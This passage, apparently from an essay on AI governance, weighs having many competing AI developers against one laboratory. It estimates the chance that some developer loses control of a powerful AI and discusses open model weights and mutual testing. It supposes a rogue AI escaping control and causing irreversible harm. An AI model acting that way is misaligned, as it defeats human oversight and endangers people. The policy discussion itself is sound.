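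This approach could lower c, but it might raise m. Suppose each developer of a very powerful AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of it. With ten developers, the chance that at least one loses control is about 40 per cent. Naam's approach then works only if the other nine systems can contain the rogue one before it does irreversible harm. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that one model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

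Openness is also a matter of degree. Naam thinks that competition between several companies that keep their model weights private is much safer than a single laboratory, and that releasing weights openly adds to the benefit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less sure about releasing weights, because it helps independent safety researchers and reduces concentration but also enables more people to misuse a model.

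A government could keep several developers in business and have them test each other's systems without publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. Like buying military AI from several suppliers, this would restrain the head of one company much more than it would restrain a president.
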